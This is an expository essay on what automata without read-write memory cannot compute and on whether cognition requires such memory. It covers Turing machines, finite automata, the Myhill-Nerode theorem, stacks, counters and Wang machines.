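# Read-write memory: what systems without it cannot compute, and whether cognition requires it

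## The claim, and what "memory" means in it

Read-write memory is a store that a system can change and later consult, and that is separate from the rules controlling the system. A person's notebook and a computer's memory chips are examples. Automata theory, the mathematical study of idealised machines, includes proofs that machines without such a store cannot compute certain functions. A function here is any rule that assigns one output to each input, whatever mechanism carries it out. Several cognitive scientists and philosophers have concluded from these proofs that any cognitive system must have read-write memory. Others accept the proofs but dispute the conclusion.

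Pantano (2014) gives the barest version of the claim in two sentences of an Italian monograph, *Proposta di nuovi strumenti per comprendere come funziona la cognizione*. Pantano writes that memory is fundamental, that no cognitive system can exist without it, and that, according to automata theory, a system without memory is limited in the functions it can compute. In this passage, Pantano names no theorem and does not say what counts as lacking memory.

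In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King give the best-known developed version of the claim. They argue that neuroscience should take an addressable read-write memory as one of its foundations. In an addressable memory, a signal retrieves an item by its location or by the label it is filed under. Gallistel restates the reasoning in *Learning and Representation* (2017). A brain works out facts about the world by combining information that arrives at different times, so something must carry the old information forward in a usable form until the new information comes. Gallistel calls these carriers symbols, and uses the word signals for whatever carries information from one place to another. In a computer, the signals are pulses of current and the symbols are patterns of bits in a memory register. In a nervous system, the signals include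 the electrical impulses of nerve cells, and nobody yet knows what physical form the symbols take. Researchers call the physical change that stores something learned an engram. Gallistel's standard example of the need for one is dead reckoning, in which an ant or a sailor keeps track of position by adding up the distance and direction of each movement. On this view, some mechanism that serves the same function as Turing's tape is "essential to computation and representation".

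### Turing's person with pencil and paper

The tape comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing asked which numbers a person or machine can calculate by finite means. He defended his answer by analysing someone doing a sum. In the paper, "computer" means that person.

The person writes symbols on paper, which Turing imagines ruled into squares like a child's arithmetic book and then simplifies to a single row. There are only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The number of "states of mind" is finite for the same reason. The person can see at most a fixed number of squares at once. Each step changes at most one symbol, or shifts attention to a square within a fixed distance. What the person does at each step depends only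 on the symbols in view and the present state of mind.

Without the paper, these limits would severely restrict the person's calculations. Turing notes that the person can always avoid a more complicated state of mind by writing more symbols. His example is a very long mathematical article that refers back to Theorem 157767733443477. No reader recognises that number at a glance, but a reader can compare it with another number one figure at a time, ticking the figures off in pencil. He then removes the state of mind altogether by supposing that the person stops after every step, forgets everything, and leaves a note saying how to carry on. The note and the symbols on the paper together determine the whole progress of the calculation.

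All of these marks are outside the person's head. They are an external memory, meaning marks that a system makes in its surroundings and later reads. Turing analysed what the person and the paper can compute together.

Turing's machine copies this arrangement. It has a finite number of states and a head that scans one square of an endless tape at a time. A state is the internal condition that, together with the current input, determines what the machine does next. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland lists six things the machine can do: read the symbol under the head, write a new one in its place, shift the tape one square left, shift it one square right, change state, and halt. Each instruction specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters, and whether it then moves or halts. The tape holds the input at the start, working notes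 during the computation, and the output at the end. Copeland explains that the tape is endless because Turing wanted to show that the machine cannot do some tasks even with unlimited working memory and time.

One of Turing's examples shows how a machine uses its notes. The machine has five states and prints 001011011101111 and so on, with each block of 1s longer by one than the block before. It prints these figures on every other square and keeps the squares between them for marks. After finishing a block, the machine goes back over it and writes an x beside each 1. It then runs to the end of the row and prints a 1, returns to find an x, erases it, runs to the end again and prints another 1. When no x remains, it prints a 0 and begins again. A block of three 1s gets three x's, so the machine prints four new 1s, one before the first erasure and one after each erasure. The machine has no state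 that stands for "three". It stores the count on the tape, in marks it made itself, so five states are enough however long the blocks grow. With the same five states but no tape, a machine running without input would soon fall into a repeating cycle.

A machine's state also holds information. Copeland calls it a second form of working memory, which can record, for instance, whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1. But the machine's description, the specification of its rules or wiring, fixes the number of states in advance, while the amount of tape the machine can use has no fixed limit.

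Pantano says a Turing machine needs the tape to record the instructions. That fits what Turing called a universal machine, which reads another machine's rules off its tape and then behaves as that machine would. But the five-state machine has its instructions built into the head and uses the tape for notes. Pantano also writes of a Turing machine comparing what it reads with its own memory, by which he seems to mean the built-in rules. So within one short passage, the word "memory" covers both a tape that the machine can rewrite and rules that it cannot.

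### Three ways of lacking memory

A memoryless system's output depends only on its present input. A simple doorbell is memoryless because it rings while someone presses the button, regardless of earlier presses. Circuits of logic gates without feedback are also memoryless, and Akhlaghpour (2020) notes in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* that they can do exactly what look-up tables can do. A look-up table lists the output for every possible input, so nothing has to be worked out. The table's description fixes the size of the largest input it can handle.

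A system can have memory even if none of its parts does. *A mathematical approach to resilience* (2020) reports a theorem that any system that has memory and takes its inputs in discrete steps is equivalent to memoryless systems suitably wired together, and that feedback is crucial to the wiring.

A finite automaton has a fixed, finite number of states and no other memory. A lamp with a pull cord has two states, on and off, and each tug switches it from one to the other. Akhlaghpour gives the example of an automaton that finds the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7. Seven states are enough, one for each possible remainder. If the remainder so far is r and the next digit is d, the new remainder is that of 10r + d. For 365, the automaton goes from 3 to 1 (since 36 leaves 1) and stays at 1 (since 15 leaves 1), and it stores only the current remainder, not the digits it has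 read. No finite automaton can check whether the brackets in a string of any length balance, because the number of brackets still open may exceed any fixed number of states. Mathematicians call a set of strings a regular language if some finite automaton can tell its members apart from all other strings, so the set of balanced strings of brackets is not a regular language.

Whether a finite automaton "has memory" depends partly on how the word is used. Trettenbrein (2016), in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, says that it does, and measures its memory by the number of its states. It has no tape, however. Piccinini (2004) traces the notion of a finite automaton to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described networks of idealised nerve cells in logical terms. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* calls such networks "Turing machines without tapes".

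The remaining case is a system that can read its store but not write to it, such as a music box. The pins on its drum hold a tune and the comb reads them, but playing changes only the drum's position. A music box may hold a lot of information and still have nowhere to record what happens to it. Because the pins are fixed and the drum has a fixed number of positions, the box is a finite automaton. DNA is a rough biological parallel. Gallistel treats its sequences as symbols that carry forward information built up over evolution. Cells read them constantly, but on the usual view an animal does not write what it learns into them.

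Gallistel and King order their chapter on architectures similarly, starting with look-up tables, adding states to get finite automata, and then adding memory registers. Unlike the music box, a tape recorder can play back what it has recorded. The store must also keep its contents stable between writing and reading. Pantano remarks that a container whose contents drift would be useless as a memory, and Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, describes carrying information forward in time as the basic function of memory.

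Beyond this, definitions of memory differ in what they require. Gallistel (2017), in *The Coding Question*, separates memories that a system searches by location, as nearly all computers do, from memories that it searches by supplying part of the content, as some neural networks do. *Allocentric navigation is computationally universal* describes machines whose memory is a network of linked points, rather than a row of squares, which they move through and alter. Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, uses the term most broadly. On his account, any brain-like system consists of a finite automaton plus an information store, and a system may write to the store by changing its state. In this broad sense, even the pull-cord lamp has read-write memory. The narrower sense, which requires a store distinct from the controlling rules, distinguishes the lamp from the tape recorder.

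Akhlaghpour also requires that a system matching a Turing machine be able to acquire more memory while running than its description specifies. A tape recorder with a single cassette cannot do this, and strictly speaking, it is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning behind both versions of the claim can be set out as follows.

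1. Without read-write memory, a system cannot compute certain functions.
2. Cognitive systems compute some of those functions.
3. Cognitive systems therefore have read-write memory.
4. Nothing without read-write memory is a cognitive system.

Pantano asserts the last of these and offers the first in support, without stating the middle of the argument. Gallistel and King mainly argue for the middle. They also hold that the changeable connections between nerve cells, which most neuroscientists take to store memories, cannot provide the required memory. Piccinini (2010), in *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition*, rejects this further claim but agrees that many cognitive functions require a read-write memory, though not necessarily a digital one.

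Step 1 has to be settled by mathematical proof, and what can be proved depends on which kind of system "without read-write memory" describes. A finite automaton can compute far more functions than a doorbell can. Real systems are all finite, so the useful calculation for them is how many states, or how long a look-up table, a given task would need. Experiments on artificial neural networks with and without a separate memory store add evidence about what such systems can do in practice.

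Observation has to settle step 2. That step assumes that minds compute at all, which Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes as a widely held view in cognitive science. It also needs behaviour that requires more than a finite automaton. Fitch (2014), in *Toward a Computational Framework for Cognitive Biology*, points to the human readiness to read tree structures into sequences. He takes this to require some neural equivalent of a push-down stack, a store that returns the most recent item first. Granger also places human abilities above finite automata, but well below Turing machines. Gallistel relies instead on how insects and birds navigate and hide food.

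Step 3 follows from the first two only if "memory" means the same thing throughout. If the proof concerns memoryless systems, it shows only that cognitive systems, unlike doorbells, are not memoryless, which is also true of the pull-cord lamp. If the proof concerns finite automata, the conclusion is that cognitive systems have something like the tape, either inside them or, as with Turing's calculating person, on paper. Studies of neurons and molecules provide a separate test of this step, since they may or may not find a physical store of the right kind. Mole (2014) reports in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* that Gallistel expects finding one to require something radically new in neuroscience.

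Step 4 covers every possible cognitive system, including ones that compute nothing difficult. It therefore needs an extra premise, that computing at least one function of the kind in step 1 is part of what makes a system cognitive. Philosophers dispute this premise, using organisms with little inner memory and people who have lost much of theirs as test cases. One clear example of a cognitive system with no read-write memory would refute step 4, but it would not affect the proofs or any evidence that ants or people have such a memory.

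## Proofs about machines with a fixed number of states

The first step of the argument is that a system without read-write memory cannot compute certain functions. There is one proof of this for memoryless circuits and another for finite automata, and the two proofs concern very different functions.

### Circuits without memory

A circuit of logic gates without feedback has a fixed number of input wires, which limits the length of the strings it can process. Consider parity, which is whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. For strings of eight digits, a look-up table can give the parity with 256 rows, one for each string. A circuit can compute it with seven gates, each of which takes two digits and outputs 1 if they differ. For nine digits, the table needs 512 rows and the circuit needs an eighth gate. Although a large enough circuit exists for any given length, no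 single circuit gives the parity of strings of every length.

Every such circuit has an equivalent table, and vice versa. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) proved a result of this kind for networks of idealised nerve cells. In the paper's model, a cell fires at a tick of a common clock if enough of its excitatory inputs fired at the previous tick and none of its inhibitory inputs did, and otherwise stays quiet.

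The logician Stephen Kleene spelled out the construction in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951). Suppose a network has two input cells. A record of what they did over the last three ticks has six entries, each "fired" or "quiet", so there are 64 possible records. Each yes-or-no question about the record corresponds to a set of records that count as "yes". For each record in that set, the network has one cell that fires only when the inputs match it exactly. A last cell fires if any of those cells did. The answer always comes two ticks after the end of the record, however long the record is. (Kleene leaves out questions to which complete silence is a "yes", because a cell in this model never fires without excitation.) The network is a look-up table made of cells, and it is often larger than necessary. In one of Kleene's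 examples, 40 of the 64 records count as "yes", but a much smaller network gives the same answers because only one of the two input cells matters.

Such a network has to hold the earlier entries until the last one arrives, which it does by passing signals along chains of cells. McCulloch and Pitts use the resulting delays to model an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their network, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one tick ago, or if the cold receptor fired three ticks ago but not two ticks ago. The wiring determines how far back an input can affect the network's response, in this case three ticks.

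When the connections form a loop, however, a signal can travel around it indefinitely, so whether a cell fires now may depend on an event arbitrarily far in the past. McCulloch and Pitts also analyzed networks with loops, but Kleene found that part of their paper obscure and worked out his own theory.

### Finite automata

The standard definition of a finite automaton comes from the computer scientists Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959). They thought Turing's machine too general to be a realistic model of actual computers, because nobody can say in advance how much tape it will need. Their automaton has four parts:

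- a finite set S of states
- a table M that gives the next state, M(s, a), for every state s and input symbol a
- a starting state
- a set F of final states

The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and changes state according to the table. It accepts the string if it is in a final state when the string ends, and otherwise rejects it.

Rabin and Scott extend M from single symbols to whole strings, so that M(s, x) is the state the automaton reaches if it starts in s and reads all of x. If a string consists of a part x followed by a part y, then

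M(s, xy) = M(M(s, x), y).

The beginning x of an input affects the rest of the run only through the state in which it leaves the automaton. If two beginnings lead to the same state, the automaton will process any continuation the same way after either one. All the impossibility proofs below use this fact.

Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd". The automaton starts in "even", a 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 11010, it goes through odd, even, even, odd and odd. With "odd" as the final state, it accepts the string. This is the pull-cord lamp from earlier, with a 1 for each tug. Two states are enough for strings of any length, whereas the circuits needed a new design for each length.

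The seven-state automaton for remainders on division by 7 has a table with 70 entries, one for each pair of state and digit. When it reads a digit d, it replaces the current remainder r with the remainder of 10r + d. This works because writing d after a number N produces 10N + d. If N = 7q + r, then 10N + d = 70q + 10r + d, and 70q is a multiple of 7, so the new remainder depends only on r and d.

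McCulloch and Pitts's networks are also finite automata. Kleene argued that a network with m inner cells has at most 2ᵐ firing patterns, and that the present pattern and inputs determine the next pattern, so the patterns are states in the sense defined above.

A network that learns still has a fixed number of states if it has a fixed number of connections, each with a fixed number of settings. Kleene considers connections that start to work only after the two cells they join have fired at the same time. A cell with r such connections has 2ʳ⁺¹ possible states, because the cell is either firing or quiet and each connection either works or does not. McCulloch and Pitts had similarly shown that a network with unchanging connections and an extra loop can replace one with a changeable connection. They thought learning in the brain involved lasting physical change, and did not mean this as an account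 of it. But the equivalence matters for the dispute over whether changeable connections could be the memory that Gallistel and King are looking for, because in a network of fixed size such connections only add states.

Kleene also proved the converse, that McCulloch-Pitts networks can do anything that any other finite automaton can. He described exactly which events in its past a finite automaton can detect and called them "regular", hence the term "regular languages". These events are built from patterns of fixed length by allowing either of two patterns, following one pattern with another, or repeating a pattern any number of times. Every regular event has a McCulloch-Pitts network that detects it. Kleene (1956) is the published version of the memorandum. The theory assumes that all cells keep time together and never misfire, and Kleene called the second assumption unrealistic for living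 neurons.

McCulloch and Pitts ended their paper by comparing their networks with Turing's machine. A network with a tape and the means to scan and move it can compute every number that a Turing machine can, and no others. Without a tape, a network with loops can compute some of these numbers, "but no others, and not all of them". They say both claims are easy to show but give no proof. Kleene proved one limit on networks without a tape in 1951, and suggested thinking of a Turing machine as a finite automaton that can store information in its environment and retrieve it later.

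### Which pasts a machine must keep apart

Kleene observed that an automaton with r states can register only which of r classes its past falls into. The Myhill-Nerode theorem turns this observation into an exact test of whether a finite automaton can recognize a given set of strings. Rabin and Scott published John Myhill's version of the theorem and a simplified form of Anil Nerode's. The simplified form follows.

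Two beginnings of strings, x and y, are equivalent with respect to a set of strings U if, for every continuation z, the string xz is in U exactly when yz is in U. Each class consists of all the beginnings that are equivalent to one another. By the theorem, U is a regular language if and only if there are finitely many classes.

Suppose some automaton accepts exactly the strings in U. If x and y lead it to the same state, then for every z it accepts both xz and yz or rejects both, so x and y are equivalent. There are therefore at most as many classes as states. Conversely, suppose there are finitely many classes. Then we can build an automaton whose states are the classes. From the class of x, the symbol a leads to the class of xa, and the final states are the classes of the strings in U. This automaton accepts exactly the strings in U, and it has the fewest states possible because any automaton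 for U needs at least one state per class.

The theorem therefore also gives the exact number of states that a regular language needs. For example, if two numbers leave remainders 3 and 5 when divided by 7, writing the digit 5 after each gives numbers with the same remainders as 35 and 55, and only the first is a multiple of 7. For every pair of different remainders, some digit separates them in this way, so there are seven classes, and no automaton with six states can recognise the multiples of 7.

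For balanced brackets, the test goes as follows.

1. Consider the beginnings "(", "((", "(((" and so on.
2. Choose any two of them, one with i opening brackets and the other with j, where i and j differ.
3. Add i closing brackets to both.
4. The string that began with i opening brackets is now balanced, and the other is not.
5. The two beginnings are therefore in different classes. Since this holds for every pair, there are infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton recognises balanced brackets.

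Rabin and Scott's example is a row of 0s, a single 1, and another row of 0s of the same length. If rows of n and m 0s, where n and m are different, were in the same class, the automaton would wrongly accept n 0s followed by a 1 and m 0s.

The theorem establishes how many different pasts a system must keep apart, but not how the system does so. A tape would be enough for brackets, and so would a single counter with no upper limit. A network that grew new cells while running might also be enough, and Akhlaghpour lists growth among the ways a network could gain memory. So the proof shows that a fixed set of states is not enough, but not that the missing part has to be a store like Turing's tape.

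The impossibility also disappears if there is a limit on how deeply the brackets are nested. Wells, in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, a doctoral thesis in cognitive psychology, describes an automaton that checks brackets nested up to three deep with four states, one for each number of brackets that can be open. For a depth of 50, the same design takes 51 states. (Rabin and Scott's definition requires one more, for strings that already contain an error, because the table must cover every case, whereas Wells's automaton stops at an error.) A Turing machine that marks off matching pairs on its tape needs only three states at any depth, but it has to move back and forth along the tape repeatedly. For k opening brackets followed by k closing ones, it takes 2(k + 1)² + 2k steps, and the automaton takes 2k. At a depth of 50, the Turing machine takes 5,302 steps and the automaton takes 100. Wells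 suggests that the well-known limitations of finite automata may have drawn attention away from advantages like this one.

Textbooks often prove the same limit with the pumping argument. Suppose an automaton with k states accepts every balanced string, and give it k opening brackets followed by k closing ones. Counting the starting state, it occupies k + 1 states in turn while it reads the opening brackets, so it must occupy some state twice. The brackets it reads between those two occasions take it around a loop. If they are deleted, the automaton still ends in the same state and accepts the string, which now has too few opening brackets. If they are repeated, or "pumped", it accepts a string with too many. *Limitations to Computing*, a textbook chapter, uses this argument for 0s followed by an equal number of 1s, and lists strings of 1s of prime length as another language beyond finite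 automata. If an automaton accepts a string of p 1s, where p is prime, and goes around a loop of length q while reading it, then it also accepts the string made by going around the loop another p times. That string has length p + pq, or p(1 + q), which is not prime. The argument can prove that a language is not regular but not that it is regular, because some languages that are not regular can also be pumped without producing a string outside the language.

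A finite automaton cannot recognise the primes even when they are written in binary instead of as rows of 1s. Minsky and Papert (1966) proved in *Unrecognizable Sets of Numbers* that if a finite automaton recognises a set of numbers, the count of members below n can grow only in severely restricted ways. The primes violate these restrictions because there are about n / log n of them below n.

Letting the automaton guess does not help either. Rabin and Scott considered automata that have several possible moves at each step and that accept a string if any series of choices leads to a final state. An ordinary automaton can do the same by keeping track of all the states that the guessing automaton could be in. If the guessing automaton has k states, the ordinary one needs at most 2ᵏ, one for each set of those states, which may be a large number but is still fixed. Rabin and Scott also showed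 that going back over the input adds no power.

### Multiplication

The automata described so far output only yes or no. To compute a sum or a product, an automaton needs a second table that gives an output for each state and input. *On the impossibility to add and multiply* (Gerla and Tortoriello, 2015) introduces the idea with a coin-operated lift that has two states, "paid" and "not paid". Pressing 3 takes the passenger to the third floor in the "paid" state and does nothing in the "not paid" state.

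Their adding machine also has two states, "carry" and "no carry". It reads two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and outputs one digit of the sum for each pair. For 972 + 48, the pairs are (2, 8), (7, 4), (9, 0) and (0, 0), with zeros filling the empty places. The machine outputs 0, 2 and 0, carrying each time, and then 1, which gives 1020 when written from right to left. It works for numbers of any length because it only has to keep track of whether there is a carry.

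No finite automaton can multiply under the same arrangement. The proof uses powers of two, which in binary are a 1 followed by zeros. Multiplying 2ⁿ by itself gives 2²ⁿ, a 1 followed by twice as many zeros. Suppose a machine with four states could multiply, and its input is 32 × 32, or 2⁵ × 2⁵. With the lowest digits first, the machine reads five pairs (0, 0), then the pair (1, 1), then (0, 0) at every later step. The product, 1,024, is a 1 followed by ten zeros, so the machine must output 0 at steps 1 to 10 and 1 at step 11.

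From step 7 onwards, the input never changes. The machine has only four states, so it must be in the same state at the start of at least two of the five steps from 7 to 11. Since the input is constant, the machine repeats the same series of states and outputs from the first of those two steps onwards. The first pass through this series ends before step 11, so every output in it is 0. The machine therefore outputs 0 at step 11 and at every later step, so the 1 never appears.

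The same reasoning works for a machine with k states and any n greater than k. After reading the pair (1, 1), the machine must output at least k zeros and then a 1, while its input stays the same. Letting it answer a fixed number of steps late only makes the run of zeros longer.

Gerla and Tortoriello's proof uses powers of ten and looks at an earlier part of the run, when the machine is reading the zeros at the end of both numbers and has to keep count of them. If it were in the same state after three pairs of zeros as after seven, it could not go on to give different answers for 10³ × 10³ and 10⁷ × 10⁷. So it needs a different state for each number of zeros, and that number has no limit. This is Nerode's test applied to a machine with outputs. They point out that a person doing long multiplication has the same problem and solves it by writing the intermediate results on paper.

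Kleene had used the argument from constant input in 1951 to prove his own limit. His example is an automaton that must check whether a cell has fired at every square-numbered tick (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and at no other. The gaps between squares keep growing, so eventually the automaton starts to cycle before a gap ends and cannot detect that the next firing is due. Gerla and Tortoriello draw another consequence, that an automaton running without input can print the digits of a number forever only if the digits eventually repeat, which means that the number is a fraction of two whole numbers. The digits that Turing's five-state machine prints never settle into a repeating pattern, so the machine needs its tape.

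The impossibility applies only when both factors can vary. A finite automaton can easily multiply by a fixed number. To multiply by 3 in decimal, it needs three states, one for each possible carry (0, 1 or 2).

### How the input arrives

Addition took two states because the digits arrived in pairs. If the whole of one number arrives before the other begins, the machine has to hold the entire first number in its state, because it cannot output even the lowest digit of the sum until the second number starts. If the second number is zero, the sum is the first number, and the machine must produce it from the state it was in when the first number ended. Different first numbers must therefore leave the machine in different states. Numbers of eight binary digits require at least 256 states, and each additional digit doubles that minimum, so no fixed number of states is enough for numbers of every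 length.

The order of the digits also matters. A machine that receives pairs of ordinary digits with the highest first may have to wait indefinitely before it can output anything. For example, 3333 + 6666 is 9999 but 3333 + 6667 is 10000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last pair. Computer designers avoid this by allowing negative digits. The machine can then output 1, 0, 0, 0 and end with either 0 or −1, since 10000 − 1 is 9999.

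*Some Characterizations of Functions Computable in On-Line Arithmetic* (Muller, 1994) shows that a finite automaton can add numbers in this form, take the larger of two, and multiply or divide by a fixed whole number, but cannot multiply two numbers that both vary, or divide one by the other. More generally, any reasonably smooth function that a finite automaton can compute in this form has a graph made of straight pieces with rational coefficients.

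Muller's proof also relies on two inputs that lead to the same state. With enough digits, there are more possible numbers than the automaton has states, so two different numbers, x and z, must leave it in the same state. Adding the same digits to both then produces the same further output. A small increase in x therefore changes the result by the same amount as an equal increase in z, so the function has the same slope at both points. Every interval contains such a pair, and for a smooth function this is possible only if the slope is constant. The automaton therefore cannot compute x², which has a different slope at every point.

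Whether a finite automaton can answer a question sometimes depends on how the input is written. Powers of two are easy to recognise in binary, since the automaton only has to check for a 1 followed by nothing but 0s. It cannot recognise them when they are written as rows of strokes, with eight strokes for 8. The gaps between successive powers grow without limit, so eventually the automaton starts to cycle before it reaches the next power, as it does with Kleene's squares.

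A claim that a system without read-write memory cannot compute a function must therefore also specify how the inputs reach the system. This affects the second step of the argument, that cognitive systems compute some of the functions in question. Gallistel's case starts from information that arrives at different times, which is the arrangement that makes addition hard for a finite automaton. But information that arrives over time does not always have to be kept in full. In dead reckoning, an ant can add each movement to a running total and keep only the total. If the ant's only task is to get home, Nerode's test puts all outward journeys that end in the same place in one class. The number of states the ant needs then depends on how many places it must tell apart, not on the number of steps in the journey.

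## Proofs about which kinds of memory lift the limit

A finite automaton cannot check balanced brackets because it would have to distinguish between an unlimited number of possible input histories. Any memory that lifts this limit must therefore grow with the input. Mathematicians have worked out which additions are enough, and some are much more limited than a tape that the machine can read, write and erase.

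### Re-reading without writing

Rabin and Scott proved that going back over the input adds no power to a finite automaton. At each step, their two-way automaton moves one square left or right or stays where it is, and it accepts the string if it runs off the right-hand end in a final state. For every such machine, there is an ordinary automaton that reads the string once from left to right and accepts the same strings. John Shepherdson published a more elegant proof in the same journal in 1959. Doczkal and Smolka adapted it and checked their version by computer in *Two-Way Automata in Coq* (2016).

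Suppose the string consists of a beginning x followed by a remainder z. The machine may cross between them many times, but it cannot write on x, so x is the same at every visit. What happens on a return visit depends only on x and the state in which the machine enters it. A finite table can therefore record every way x can affect what the machine does on z. One entry gives the state in which the machine first leaves x, and for each state in which it might return, another entry gives the state in which it next leaves. An entry is "never" if the machine gets stuck inside x or repeats the same moves there forever. For a machine with n states, the table has n + 1 entries, each with n + 1 possible values, so there are at most (n + 1)ⁿ⁺¹ tables, or 256 for three states.

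If two beginnings have the same table, the machine behaves the same way on any remainder that follows them, so they are equivalent by Nerode's test. Because there are finitely many tables, there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the language is regular.

An ordinary automaton can keep the current table in its state and update it with each symbol. Suppose it has the table for x and the next symbol is a. To fill in an entry for xa, it starts with the two-way machine's move on a in the relevant state. If the move is to the right, the machine leaves, and its new state is the entry. If the move is to the left, the table for x gives the state in which the machine would return to a, and the automaton then takes the move for that state. If the same state occurs on a twice, the machine is looping, and the entry is "never". Escallón and Nipkow's *Two-Way Deterministic Finite Automata* (2025)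 gives another computer-checked proof, following the textbook version in Kozen's *2DFAs and Regular Sets* (1977).

Moving back along the tape can still save many states. If markers show where the tape ends, a two-way automaton needs only 12 states to recognize strings of a's and b's whose tenth symbol from the end is an a: one for running to the end, ten for counting back, and one for running off to the right if the tenth symbol is an a. An ordinary automaton can't detect the end in advance, so it needs a separate state for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the last ten symbols.

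### One stack, or a tape as long as the input

A push-down stack is a memory in which the machine can add or remove only the top item. An automaton with a stack of unlimited height can check that a row of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. It adds an item for each a, removes one for each b, and accepts if the stack empties exactly when the string ends. It can check balanced brackets in the same way, even with several kinds of bracket, because each item can record which kind is open.

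The same automaton cannot check whether rows of a's, b's and c's are equally long. Matching the b's against the a's uses up the pile, so the automaton has no record of how many c's there should be. A version of the pumping argument for stacks shows that no other way of using the pile works. Re-reading the input adds nothing to a finite automaton, but it lets an automaton with a stack compare the a's with the b's, return to the start, and then compare the b's with the c's.

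Now suppose the machine has no stack but can write on the squares that hold the input. It can check aabb by replacing one a with X and one b with Y in each round. The following machine has four working states, for finding an a, finding a b, going back, and making a final check.

| Steps | What the machine does | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the first a to X | X a b b |
| 2–3 | Moves right to the first b and changes it to Y | X a Y b |
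| 4–5 | Moves left to the X, then one square right | X a Y b |
| 6 | Changes the a to X | X X Y b |
| 7–8 | Moves right past the Y and changes the b to Y | X X Y Y |
| 9–10 | Moves left to the nearest X, then one square right | X X Y Y |
| 11–13 | Meets a Y instead of an a, runs right over the Ys to a blank square, and accepts | X X Y Y |

On aab, the machine reaches the blank square in the second round without finding a b, and rejects the string. It also rejects abb, because it finds a leftover b during the final check. As with Wells's machine for brackets, the number of states does not depend on the length of the input. By marking off one a, one b and one c in each round, a similar machine can check that a row of a's is followed by equally long rows of b's and c's, which a machine with only a single stack cannot do.

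Textbooks call a machine that uses no squares beyond its input a linear bounded automaton. It can do more than an automaton with one stack, but less than a Turing machine. With n squares, m symbols and k states, it has at most k × n × mⁿ possible combinations of state, head position and tape contents. For ten squares, two symbols and four states, that is 40,960. A run with more steps than there are combinations must have repeated one and will never end, so it is always possible to find out whether such a machine accepts a given string. A Turing machine with unlimited tape could therefore go through a numbered list of all linear bounded automata, find out whether the first accepts the first string, the second accepts the second string and so on, and give the opposite answer each time. It would disagree with every linear bounded automaton on at least one string, so none of them gives the same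 answers on all strings.

### Queues, two stacks and two counters

A finite automaton with two stacks can simulate any Turing machine. The left stack holds the part of the tape to the left of the head, and the right stack holds the rest, with the squares nearest the head on top. To move the head one square right, the automaton moves the top item of the right stack to the left stack. To write, it replaces the top item of the right stack.

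A single queue is also enough, although a single stack is not. A queue releases the oldest item first, so an automaton can go through its entire contents by moving items from the front to the back, changing one on the way. Even a very restricted kind of queue is enough. In Emil Post's "tag" systems, each step removes a fixed number of letters from the front of a string and adds a word at the back that depends only on the first letter removed. Minsky (1961) proved in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* that tag systems that remove six letters at a time can simulate any Turing machine.

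The same paper has an even simpler memory, made of two counters. A counter holds one whole number, and the machine can add 1 to it, subtract 1 from it, and test whether it is zero. To see why this is enough, we can read a stack of 0s and 1s as a binary number whose last digit is the top item. Putting a 1 on top of 101 gives 1011, so the number goes from 5 to 11. Adding an item doubles the number and then adds the item, while removing one halves the number and leaves the item as the remainder. So two numbers can replace two stacks if the machine can double and halve them.

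Minsky packs several numbers into one by using them as exponents of different primes. The pair 2 and 1, for example, becomes 2² × 3¹, or 12. Adding 1 to the second number means multiplying by 3, which gives 36, or 2² × 3². To test whether the second number is zero, the machine checks whether the packed number is divisible by 3. One counter holds the packed number, and the other is needed for the arithmetic. To multiply by 3, the machine repeatedly takes 1 from the first counter and adds 3 to the second until the first is empty, then moves the total back.

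Minsky describes the counters as two blank tapes, each with a single mark at its end. The machine never writes on either tape. It stores a number by placing a head that many squares from the mark, so its memory is only the positions of its two heads. This also explains why the theorem about re-reading holds only for one tape. Rabin and Scott had already observed that automata moving back and forth over two tapes do not reduce to one-way automata. Minsky also shows that, as a consequence, there is a universal Turing machine whose tape never holds more than three 1s, with every other square blank.

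The theorem requires the input and the answer to be coded as powers of 2. To compute a function of n, Minsky's two counters start with 2ⁿ in one and 0 in the other. Minsky saw no way to remove this coding. A machine that reads its input from a separate tape doesn't need the input coded in advance, because it can build up the packed number as it reads.

The method is also very slow. A Turing machine tape with twenty 1s in a row represents the number 1,048,575. Minsky's coding uses this as a power of 2, which gives a number more than 300,000 digits long, and the machine has to count up to it one unit at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the definition of a computable function deliberately ignores how long the computation takes. Two counters are enough by that definition, but they would be no use to an animal with only minutes or years to find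 an answer.

### Writing without erasing

The logician Hao Wang showed in 1957 that a universal machine does not need to erase. His machine cannot remove a mark once it has made one. It has four kinds of instruction: move left, move right, mark the current square, and jump to another point in the program if the current square has a mark (Neary, Woods and colleagues, 2014, *Wang's B machines are efficiently universal*).

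Such a machine can carry out one step of an ordinary Turing machine by writing a new copy of the whole tape further along, with the required change, and then ignoring the old copy. In Neary and colleagues' version, three squares stand for each square of the original tape. The last two are 10 for a 0 and 01 for a 1, and the first is marked only if the original machine's head is on the original square. Minsky's version is simpler because a universal machine can work with three marks, so the machine has to copy only these marks and the gaps between them. Alternate squares start out blank, so the machine can use them to record what it has already copied.

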